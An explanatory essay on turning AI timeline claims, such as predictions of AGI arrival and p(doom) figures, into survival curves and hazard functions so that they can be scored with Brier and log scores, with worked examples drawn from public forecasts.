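# Stating AI timeline claims as hazard functions so that they can be scored over time

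## Why undated claims about AI escape scoring

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some large effect on the world. Forecasters most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Others forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, or a catastrophe in which AI kills or disempowers most of humanity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the range of forecasts at months to decades.

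Statisticians in other fields use survival curves and hazard functions to forecast when something will happen, such as a patient's death or the failure of a machine part. A survival curve gives the probability that the event has not happened by each date. A hazard function gives the rate at which the forecaster expects the event at each date, provided it has not already happened. A judge can score either one as the years pass. Public claims about AI rarely take either form, and many give no date.

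### Four claims and what would count against them

In 2025 Elon Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The remark is in a list by jessicata, who collects and evaluates AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong. His prediction has a deadline, 31 December 2026, and a definition strict enough to check. If some human still beats every machine at some task on that date, Musk was wrong.

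Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told a press conference on 21 January 2025 that "AGI is coming very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), which argues that the term has no precise meaning, opens by quoting the remark. Because Son gave no date, no observation by any date counts against his claim. In 2030 a listener may feel that "very, very soon" has passed while Son feels that it hasn't, and nothing in the remark would settle the disagreement. "Decades away" is a little better, because an arrival within a few years would refute it, although a long wait never could.

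Predictions of AI doom often give a date that depends on when some earlier event happens. David Krueger, an AI researcher on jessicata's list, gave "about 5 years" until "the real AI" and expected human extinction "probably within a few years of its development". Five years without the real AI would count against the first prediction but not the second, which applies only once the real AI exists. If the real AI came in 2030 and people were still alive in 2040, that would count against the second prediction without refuting it, because Krueger said "probably". Many people reduce views of this kind to a "p(doom)", a single probability that AI ends in catastrophe. An undated p(doom) of 20 percent is compatible with every further year of survival, and also with a catastrophe, because things with a probability of 20 percent do happen.

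Sceptics also make an undated claim, that AGI will not come from current technology. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). An AGI that came from scaling would count against them whenever it arrived, but no delay could ever quite prove them right. Son's claim has the opposite problem, because AGI's arrival could prove it right but no delay could prove it wrong. Even arrival might not settle the sceptics' claim if the system were a scaled-up language model with a new component, since both camps could cite it as support.

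In 2024 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years", a remark quoted again in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). The claim gives a number of years but can't be scored, because the delay is measured against a world in which OpenAI acted differently, which nobody will ever observe.

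Forecasters have long benefited from this sort of vagueness. In a master class that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described how well-known pundits sound daring without committing themselves to anything, by giving a vivid scenario but no time frame or likelihood. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past forecasts that looked ten years ahead or more, and the first obstacle it reports is that many are too imprecise to judge. Dated claims can be shown to be wrong, and most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata evaluated had overestimated progress. This partly reflects who makes such predictions, since, as jessicata points out, people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot of AI in the first place. Another selection effect favours vague claims, because a remark like Son's can never be counted as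 a failure.

### "Off on timing"

Tetlock had earlier spent some twenty years collecting and scoring experts' forecasts of political and economic events for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts who turned out wrong rarely said so. They insisted that they were "just off on timing", or almost right, or wrong for the right reasons, according to a New Yorker review of the book that a blog reposted as *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (2005). The book's first chapter, available from Barnes & Noble as *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, gives an example from 2004. When no weapons of mass destruction had turned up in Iraq, some supporters of the invasion replied that searchers would still find them, "so, be patient". A similar case in AI is Musk, who said the year before he named 2026 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025.

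According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book's fourth chapter, Tetlock judged the "off on timing" defence against Bayesian updating, the rule for how far a belief should move when evidence comes in. An expert might be 80 percent sure of a theory, give a rival theory the other 20 percent, and agree beforehand that a certain outcome is four times as likely if the rival is true. If that outcome occurs, the odds should fall from 4 to 1 to even, and the expert should be 50 percent sure of the original theory. An expert who says "off on timing" and stays at 80 percent has not made the update that their own estimates require.

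Still, the defence is sometimes legitimate. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) compare forecasters with structural engineers, who cannot predict when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how fast the risk rises with the steepness of the slope and the type of soil. The engineer's estimate may have been right even if the house is still standing after ten years. Likewise, an AI forecaster can be right about the causes and honestly uncertain about the pace.

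The value of the "off on timing" defence depends on what the forecaster had said about later dates. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2025, 40 percent for the ten years after that, and 10 percent for later or never. When 2025 ends without AGI, the remaining 50 points rescale to 100, so the forecaster should now give 80 percent to the next ten years and 20 percent to later or never. A second forecaster who had said 95, 4 and 1 percent should now give the same 80 and 20. Both can say with equal justification that AGI will probably arrive by 2035, but the first had given a 50 percent chance to 2025 ending without AGI, and the second only 5 percent. The defence may justify continuing to expect AGI, but it does not cancel the penalty for the missed date.

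### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

To measure that penalty, a judge needs an event, a deadline and a resolution, which is the ruling on whether the event happened in time. The event must be defined carefully. For *Will new federal elections be called in Canada before 5 April 2025?* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open defined the event as the dissolution of parliament and the issue of election writs. The date of the election itself did not matter, and a by-election did not count. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which requires wording so clear that a clairvoyant could answer without asking what the question means. They admit that their own phrase about a formally declared nuclear power did not always pass.

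Claims about AI often fail this test. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that within three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". The six months ran out in September, and jessicata ruled the claim false "in the relevant sense". Readers then argued over whether Amodei had meant lines of code, economically useful code, or something else. The problem is worse for claims about AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the term's meaning "has slipped". OpenAI's charter, as Hanna and Bender quote it, requires AGI to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

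The forecaster has to give a numerical probability. *vague verbiage in forecasting* reports a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which most interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Once there are many such numbers, a judge can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A calibrated forecaster's 90 percent predictions come true nine times in ten. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his experts' came true about seven times in ten. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast, and a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative, for example by giving a 30 percent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days.

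A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The two usual ones are the Brier score and the log score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores.

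A forecast on Jessicata's list illustrates both scores. Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) in 2025. None did. His Brier score is 0.6² = 0.36, and because he gave "no" a probability of 0.4, his log score is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The table compares his scores with those of an imaginary sceptic who gave a probability of 0.05.

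| Stated probability | Brier score if no | Brier score if yes | Log score if no | Log score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (McLau) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 5% (sceptic) | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The sceptic scores much better here, but took a larger risk. The Brier and log scores differ most near certainty. David Patterson said in 2025 that there was "zero chance we won't reach AGI by the end of next year", which gives AGI by the end of 2026 a probability of 1. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the claim gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite log score.

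Some sites add the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier score. On that doubled scale, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates that a forecaster who is always 80 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time scores 0.32, which was about average in that project's tournament. One who is 93 percent confident and right 93 percent of the time scores about 0.13, close to the best. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster scores better because they know more.

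The gap is squared because using the plain gap would reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60 percent chance. The next table gives the average penalty this forecaster should expect for stating 60, 90 or 100 percent.

| Stated probability | Plain gap | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite |

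If the penalty is the plain gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who thinks an event is more than 50 percent likely does best by claiming certainty, and one who thinks it is 40 percent likely does best by saying zero. The rule therefore rewards moderate forecasters for exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the stated probability and q is what the forecaster believes. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so reporting the true belief minimizes the expected penalty. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with showing in 1950 that forecasters cannot game the quadratic score.

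A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

The same danger applies to forecasts of when something will happen. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and compared several hypothetical forecasters. Two had the same information, but the first used the correct distribution for the remaining wait, which averaged a month, while the second assumed an average of half a month. Lower scores are better. An improper "linear" score, which rewards only the probability density at the moment of failure, ranked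 the second forecaster first, at −0.670 against −0.502. The log score correctly favored the first, at 0.992 against 1.290. Scoring AI timelines with the linear rule could therefore favor people whose dates are too early.

### What a deadline leaves out

Proper scores make dated forecasts comparable, even over long periods. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, when the last forecast period ended, specialists had been more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the samples were small.

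A dated forecast about AGI can be scored before AGI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* goes too far in saying that nobody can evaluate track records on AGI "because AGI has not arrived". In 2024 Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defined as an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant. His forecast came due when 2025 ended, and jessicata ruled that he was wrong.

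But a question with a deadline leaves out everything after it. McLau's penalty would be the same whether a model solved its first Millennium problem in January 2026 or in 2126. Similarly, two people might both give AGI a 30 percent chance by the end of 2030, though one is nearly certain it will come by 2035 and the other thinks it will probably never come. They will get identical scores on the 2030 question whatever happens. Giving probabilities for several deadlines helps. Andrew Critch gave AGI a 75 percent chance by the end of 2028 and added figures for other years, so a judge can test him more than once.

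An undated claim has no deadline, so neither formula can be applied to it. If a forecaster instead gives a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each date, a judge can score the forecast at any date. The curve also fixes in advance how much probability should move to later years if an early year passes without the event, so a forecaster who then blames bad timing can be held to it.

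## Survival curves and hazard functions

A survival curve describes the event time, T, which is the date on which the forecast event happens. The forecaster is uncertain about T and allows that the event may never happen. F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, measured in years from the day of the forecast. The survival curve is S(t) = 1 − F(t). It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level.

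Suppose a forecaster, Nora, gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 60. Her survival curve passes through 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at those years. She has put 10 points of probability on the first five years, 40 on the next fifteen and 40 on the forty after that, which average 2, 2.7 and 1 points a year. Half of her probability falls within the first 20 years, so each later point is a larger share of what remains, and the drop from 2.7 to 1 doesn't mean she expects progress to slow.

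The hazard, λ(t), is the probability per year at time t divided by the probability that the event has not happened by then: λ(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the slope of F(t).

### From the hazard to the curve and back

To get from the hazard to the survival curve, cut time into short steps of length Δ. If the event hasn't happened when a step begins, the chance of getting through that step without it is about 1 − λΔ. Reaching time t without the event means getting through every step, so S(t) is the product of all these factors. For a short step, 1 − λΔ is almost exactly exp(−λΔ), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The sum of all the λΔ up to time t is the cumulative hazard, Λ(t). Therefore

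S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), and Λ(t) = −ln S(t).

Calculus gives the same result. Because f(t) is minus the slope of S(t), the hazard f(t)/S(t) is the slope of −ln S(t). S is 1 at time 0, so integrating the hazard from 0 to t gives −ln S(t).

For Nora, Λ(5) = −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and Λ(20) = −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The average hazard between years 5 and 20 is (0.693 − 0.105)/15, or 3.9 percent a year.

| Period | S at the end | Λ at the end | Average hazard per year |
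|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 5 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.1% |
| Years 5 to 20 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 3.9% |
| Years 20 to 60 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 4.0% |

Nora's average hazard nearly doubles after year 5 and then hardly changes. Her three figures don't determine how the hazard varies within each period.

A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. A hazard of 2 per year means an 86 percent chance of the event within a year. Many people find it easier to think about the chance that the event happens this year, given that it hasn't happened before. For year n this is 1 − S(n)/S(n − 1), or 1 − exp(−λ) if the hazard is constant during the year. When the hazard is low, it almost equals the yearly chance. For example, a hazard of 3.9 percent per year gives a yearly chance of 3.8 percent. Multiplying the yearly chances of no event gives the survival curve. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*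 (2022) uses yearly chances to explain a forecast of AGI by 2036.

After s years without the event, the remaining probability rescales to 100 percent, so the chance that it happens by a later time t is 1 − S(t)/S(s). Nora's forecasts therefore change over time even if her views don't. After five years without AGI, her chance of AGI by year 20 falls from 50 percent to 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44 percent. If she keeps to the average hazards in the table, her median (the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not) moves from year 20 to between years 22 and 23, but her chance of AGI within the *next* twenty years rises from 50 to 55 percent, because the early years, when the hazard was low, have passed.

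### Constant, rising and falling hazards

A constant hazard suits events that could come at any time. *Decay Functions*, a post about building an AI forecasting bot, gives the example of a major earthquake in Seattle, whose chance of happening in the next month is about the same in January as in December. A constant hazard for AGI expresses the view that AGI depends on a breakthrough that could come in any year, and that a year without the breakthrough doesn't make it more likely the next year.

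A rising hazard represents the view that each year has a better chance than the one before, because researchers build on earlier work or because the money and computing power behind AI keep growing. The post's example is a negotiation over the US debt ceiling, in which both sides hold out until the deadline. Suppose a January forecast gives a deal a 70 percent chance, with only a tenth of that probability in the first eleven months. If there is still no deal at the start of December, the forecast should be 68 percent.

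If the hazard is falling, the risk is highest in the early years. A ceasefire, for example, is most likely to collapse in its first days. Someone who thinks that current methods will either produce AGI soon or stall has a falling hazard. So does someone who doesn't know how hard AGI is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of AGI is the same every year, and is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. The forecaster's hazard starts at the average, 5.5 percent. Twenty years without AGI would be much less likely if the yearly chance were 10 percent than if it were 1 percent, so by then the forecaster should be 87 percent sure that it is 1 percent. The forecaster's hazard is then 2.2 percent, even though the actual yearly chance has not changed.

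The next table compares three forecasters who all give a median of twenty years. One assumes a constant hazard, one a hazard that rises linearly from zero, and one a hazard of 1/(20 + t).

| Hazard | At the start | At year 20 | AGI by year 5 | AGI by year 40 | Median wait after 20 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.5% | 3.5% | 16% | 75% | 20 more years |
| Rising | 0% | 6.9% | 4% | 94% | 8 more years |
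| Falling | 5.0% | 2.5% | 20% | 67% | 40 more years |

"Twenty years" therefore tells a listener little about what the forecaster expects in the next five, or should say if the twenty years pass.

*Decay Functions* treats a constant hazard as a straight line, so that if a quarter of the period passes without the event, the probability that it will happen in the remaining time falls by about a quarter. This works for small probabilities but not for large ones. With a constant hazard, an event that starts with a 90 percent chance of happening within a period still has a 68 percent chance if it hasn't happened by the halfway point, while the straight line gives 45 percent.

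### "Always twenty years away"

People have long jibed that AGI is always twenty years away, implying that forecasters who keep moving the date must be wrong. Bostrom (2014) reports in *Superintelligence* that people in the 1940s often expected machines to reach human-level intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date had since receded "at a rate of one year per year".

A median date that recedes as time passes doesn't by itself prove an error. Under a constant hazard, the median wait is always ln 2 divided by the hazard. At 3.5 percent a year that is 19.8 years, so a forecaster with this hazard would say "about twenty years" in 1950, 1970 and 1990 without any mistake in reasoning. In the table above, the median date recedes for all three forecasters, and for the one with the falling hazard it recedes by two years for every year that passes.

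The length of the wait is still evidence about the hazard. With a hazard of 3.5 percent a year, the chance of going seventy years without AGI, roughly the period Bostrom describes, is exp(−2.45), or 9 percent. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, it is 50 percent. The seventy years favor the lower hazard by almost 6 to 1. That should move anyone who began undecided between the two, but it wouldn't settle the matter for someone with strong reasons to prefer the higher one.

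A forecaster's later estimates can also contradict an earlier curve. In the table, the forecaster with the rising hazard should say "eight more years" after twenty years without AGI. Saying "twenty" again means switching to a different curve, which the passage of time alone can't justify. New information might justify it, such as the discovery that the problem is harder than it looked, but the forecaster should then say that the forecast has changed.

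Bostrom suggests a less flattering reason for the number. Twenty years is near enough to get attention and far enough away for several unknown breakthroughs to happen first. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. Asking about earlier dates can show whether a forecaster is assuming a constant hazard or just likes the number. A constant hazard of 3.5 percent a year means a 16 percent chance within five years and 30 percent within ten. Anyone who says "twenty years" but rules out the next five is not assuming a constant hazard, and so can't use one to justify a date that keeps moving.

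### The chance that it never comes

If a hazard stays at 3.5 percent forever, the event is certain to happen eventually. Many people don't believe that about AGI, so a forecast should also include a never-arrival share, c, which is the probability that the event never happens. The survival curve then levels off at c and can be written as S(t) = c + (1 − c)S₁(t), where S₁ is the forecaster's survival curve assuming the event eventually happens. The cumulative hazard can never exceed −ln c, so the hazard has to fall toward zero.

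Nora assigns 10 percent to everything after year 60, including "never". Suppose half of that is "never". Her cumulative hazard then can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and it has already reached 2.3 by year 60. She can't continue at 4 percent a year indefinitely, because that would add the remaining 0.7 in about 17 years.

The never-arrival share grows with each year that passes without the event, because each such year rules out an early date but not "never". After t years without the event, the share is c/S(t). Nora's 5 percent becomes 5.6 percent after five years, 10 percent after twenty and 50 percent after sixty. From then on, her forecast has no median date.

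Continued investment doesn't show that the probability of never succeeding is zero. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) model a researcher who decides in each period which of several projects to fund, when only one of them can succeed. Once the search has begun, the best policy is to continue until the innovation is found, but there is a positive probability that it never will be.

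People are bad at this kind of reasoning. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, all equally likely, and a 20 percent chance of being somewhere else. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing. The students had to judge how likely it then was that the letter was in the desk at all, and how likely it was that the letter was in the next drawer.

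The answer is easiest to see with ten equally likely places for the letter, eight of them desk drawers and two outside the desk. After one empty drawer, nine places remain, seven of them in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 8/10 to 7/9, and the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 1/10 to 1/9. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 1/3. In general, if the desk has n drawers and the letter is in the desk with starting chance L, then after i empty drawers the chance is L(n − i)/(n − iL) for the desk and L/(n − iL) for the next drawer.

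Of 61 students, only 12 saw that the chance that the letter is in the desk falls while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises, and none got the numbers right. Many kept one of the two chances fixed. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues think these students saw the 80 percent as a property of the desk rather than a measure of what they knew. Someone who gives AGI an 80 percent chance of ever arriving, and repeats that figure every year whatever happens, may be making the same mistake.

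Nora's forecast follows the same pattern as the desk. If the first twenty years pass without AGI, her probability that it will ever arrive falls from 95 to 90 percent, while her hazard rises from about 2 to about 4 percent a year. Her forecast could therefore fit both a sceptic's claim that every year without AGI makes it less likely and an enthusiast's claim that it must be getting closer.

The next drawer becomes more likely to hold the object only because the searcher crosses off each empty drawer and knows how many drawers there are in total. Falk and colleagues also consider a searcher who forgets which drawers are empty and picks one at random each time, in which case both chances fall.

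| Failed searches | In the desk (careful searcher) | Next drawer (careful searcher) | In the desk (forgetful searcher) | Next drawer (forgetful searcher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

Whether a year without AGI should raise or lower the hazard for the next year depends on how closely AI research resembles a careful search, in which each failure leaves fewer places to look. A forecaster who is sure that AGI will come by 2050 if it comes at all is in the position of a careful searcher, and should expect it more strongly each year until then. AI researchers do learn from failed approaches, but nobody knows how many approaches are left to try, and a long run of failures is also a reason to think there are many.

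### A hazard estimated from past failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) tries to work out a yearly probability of AGI from little more than the fact that it hasn't happened yet. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Once a year this person hears how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and that there is still no AGI. Davidson asks what this person should believe about the future.

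The classic way to estimate the chance of a first success is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. If each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 20 percent. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

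Davidson therefore starts from a much lower chance for the first year, 1/300. After n failures the chance becomes 1/(300 + n), which has the same form as the falling hazard in the table of three forecasters. It falls slowly, from 0.33 percent to 0.27 percent after 64 failures, and the resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent. How quickly such an estimate should fall depends on how firmly the forecaster holds it. In Epoch AI's example, a hundred failures might lower an initial chance of 1/100 to 1/200, or only to 1/110 if the forecaster had been more certain of it.

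The 1/300 comes from comparisons with other ambitious technologies and with famous mathematical conjectures. Davidson calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting each 1 percent increase in total research effort gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and counting each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing power used gives 15 percent, because both were growing fast and each year therefore included more attempts. Davidson's overall estimate is 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100. This estimate includes a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible.

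*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the same report, listed here under the funder's present name, Coefficient Giving, also shows how the probability that AGI never arrives should grow with each year that passes without it. Someone who began with a 20 percent probability that AGI is impossible and a first-year chance of 1/300 should have raised that 20 percent to 23 percent by 2020. With a first-year chance of 1/10, it should have risen to 67 percent. The continued absence of AGI should therefore raise this probability most for people who expected AGI soonest. If AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, the overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. Most of that drop comes from having fewer years left, since the estimate would have fallen to 5.6 percent even with a constant hazard.

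The usual objection to the simple model is that researchers have to solve some problems before they can attempt others, so AGI can't have been as likely to arrive in 1957 as in 2020, let alone more likely. Davidson accepts this and tries models in which AGI requires several steps in order. In these models, the hazard starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. After about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's hazard, because neither kind of model contains information about how many steps are left.

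That answers the objection about shape, but it also exposes a bigger weakness. Most people arguing about AGI want to know how many steps are left, and Davidson deliberately leaves out all evidence about this, while conceding that for some people it is "the most important evidence we have". The estimate for 2036 therefore doesn't reflect what AI systems can do, and Davidson meant it as a starting point to be adjusted for that. It is more useful against the argument that decades of failure make AGI very unlikely soon. By Davidson's calculation, past failures alone can't justify a probability much below 5 percent for 2036. Anyone who goes lower must have believed from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

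## Turning a statement into a curve

Nora gave three dates with three probabilities. Most people who talk about AGI give less than that, so a judge who wants a curve has to supply more of it.

### Two or more dates

Suppose Nora had given only her first two figures, 10 percent within 5 years and 50 percent within 20. Countless curves pass through both points. A common choice is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. Its cumulative hazard is

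Λ(t) = (t/b)^k.

The scale, b, stretches the curve in time. The shape, k, determines whether the hazard rises (k above 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or falls (k below 1). Nora's figures give Λ(5) = 0.105 and Λ(20) = 0.693. Dividing the second by the first removes b and leaves 4^k = 6.58, so k = ln 6.58/ln 4 = 1.36. Putting this back into either equation gives b = 26.2 years. By year 10 the cumulative hazard is (10/26.2)^1.36 = 0.27, which means a 24 percent chance of AGI.

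A simpler method is to draw straight lines between the known values of the cumulative hazard, which makes the hazard constant between stated dates. Year 10 is a third of the way from year 5 to year 20, so Λ(10) = 0.105 + 0.588/3 = 0.301, and the chance of AGI by then is 26 percent. After the last stated date, the judge can keep the hazard at its last value.

The next table adds a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. All three curves give a 10 percent chance by year 5 and a 50 percent chance by year 20.

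| Curve | By year 1 | By year 10 | By year 40 | By year 60 | By year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.1% | 26% | 77% | 90% | 98% |
| Weibull | 1.2% | 24% | 83% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Log-normal | 0.3% | 26% | 74% | 85% | 93% |

The choice between a Weibull and a log-normal curve matters mainly outside the stated dates. For example, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after a century is 0.2 percent on the Weibull curve and about 7 percent on the log-normal one.

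A judge can check a curve's tail by fitting the curve to a forecast's earlier figures and comparing the result with a later one. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. A Weibull curve through his first two figures gives 98 percent by 2050, well above his 90 percent. A log-normal curve gives 88 percent. Legg had described his forecast as log-normal, but few speakers name a distribution.

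The early end of the curve is easier to overlook, and an example from mathematics shows the problem this can cause. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, grades his own predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In January 2026 he thought that someone would prove it by 2046. By his count, an AI proof came seven months later. He calls himself "right literally but wrong really", because he had been thinking it would take 10 to 20 years.

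Suppose that "10 to 20 years" meant a 10 percent chance of a proof within ten years and a 90 percent chance within twenty. On a Weibull curve through those points, the chance of a proof within the first seven months is about 1 in 3 million, compared with 1 in 160 under the straight-line method. The log score for "a proof within seven months" would be 14.9 on the Weibull curve and 5.1 on the straight line. Gasarch said nothing that would tell us which to use.

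The straight line is the better default. It passes through every figure the speaker gave, which a Weibull curve usually can't do when there are three or more. It also never treats an early arrival as nearly impossible unless the speaker did. No method is reliable beyond the last stated date, and a judge who has to score there should show the result for at least two curves.

### One date, or a most likely year

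In November 2026 Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This figure fixes one point on the survival curve, S = 0.35 at the end of 2027. If the hazard were constant until then, it would be 0.95 per year, and the chance of minimal AGI would be 43 percent by the middle of 2027 and, if the same hazard continued, 87 percent by the end of 2028. But Legg didn't say the hazard was constant, so his figure is compatible with anything from 0 to 65 percent by the middle of 2027 and anything from 65 to 100 percent by the end of 2028.

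A judge should therefore score the 65 percent forecast once, when 2027 ends. The Brier score will be 0.12 if minimal AGI has arrived and 0.42 if it hasn't. A judge who wants a score sooner has to assume a shape for the hazard, and should label that assumption as the judge's own.

A most likely year determines even less of the curve. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Enough readers took the title as a deadline that Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". In it they explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

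The mode comes before the median whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as most AI timelines do. Legg's 2011 forecast had its mode in 2025 and its median in 2028. The gap can be much larger. The table shows three log-normal curves that start in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, and peak in the middle of 2027.

| Median | Chance of arrival in 2027 | Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | Log score if 2027 ends without AGI |
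|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | 30% | 46% | 0.62 |
| Mid-2029 | 16% | 29% | 0.35 |
| Spring 2031 | 11% | 21% | 0.24 |

On the last curve, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, even though the chance of it arriving that year is only 11 percent. If 2027 ended without AGI, that would be a small surprise on any of these curves, but a judge who treated the title as a promise would give the paper an infinite log score.

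A modal year constrains the shape of the hazard. The probability per year is f = λS, and its slope is S(λ′ − λ²), where λ′ is the slope of the hazard. At the mode f stops rising, so λ′ must equal λ². If the hazard is 20 percent a year at the mode, it must be climbing by 4 percentage points a year. Under a constant hazard the most likely year is always the next one, so someone who names a later year can't have a constant hazard in mind. The modal year doesn't determine the median, which the judge has to get from the speaker. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since published fuller forecasts.

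### Claims without numbers

"AGI is decades away" contains no probability, so any single curve for it would be arbitrary. It is fairer to write down a set of curves consistent with the statement, score each one, and report the best and worst results.

The set of curves needs limits. If it contained every curve with a median more than twenty years away, it would include one that put 49 percent on the exact day AGI arrived, say in year 7. That curve would score very well, even though no sceptic had believed it. One reasonable limit is to allow only Weibull curves with a shape parameter between 1 and 3, so that the hazard is constant or rises smoothly. For "decades away", the median could lie between 20 and 60 years.

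The same method can turn Masayoshi Son's "very, very soon" into a curve, with a median between one and five years. Other people's use of "soon" gives a rough check on that range. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years. The next table gives the Brier scores five years after each remark.

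| Remark | Permitted chance within 5 years | Brier score if no AGI | Brier score if AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very, very soon" | 50–100% | 0.25–1.00 | 0.00–0.25 |
| "Decades away" | 0–16% | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–1.00 |

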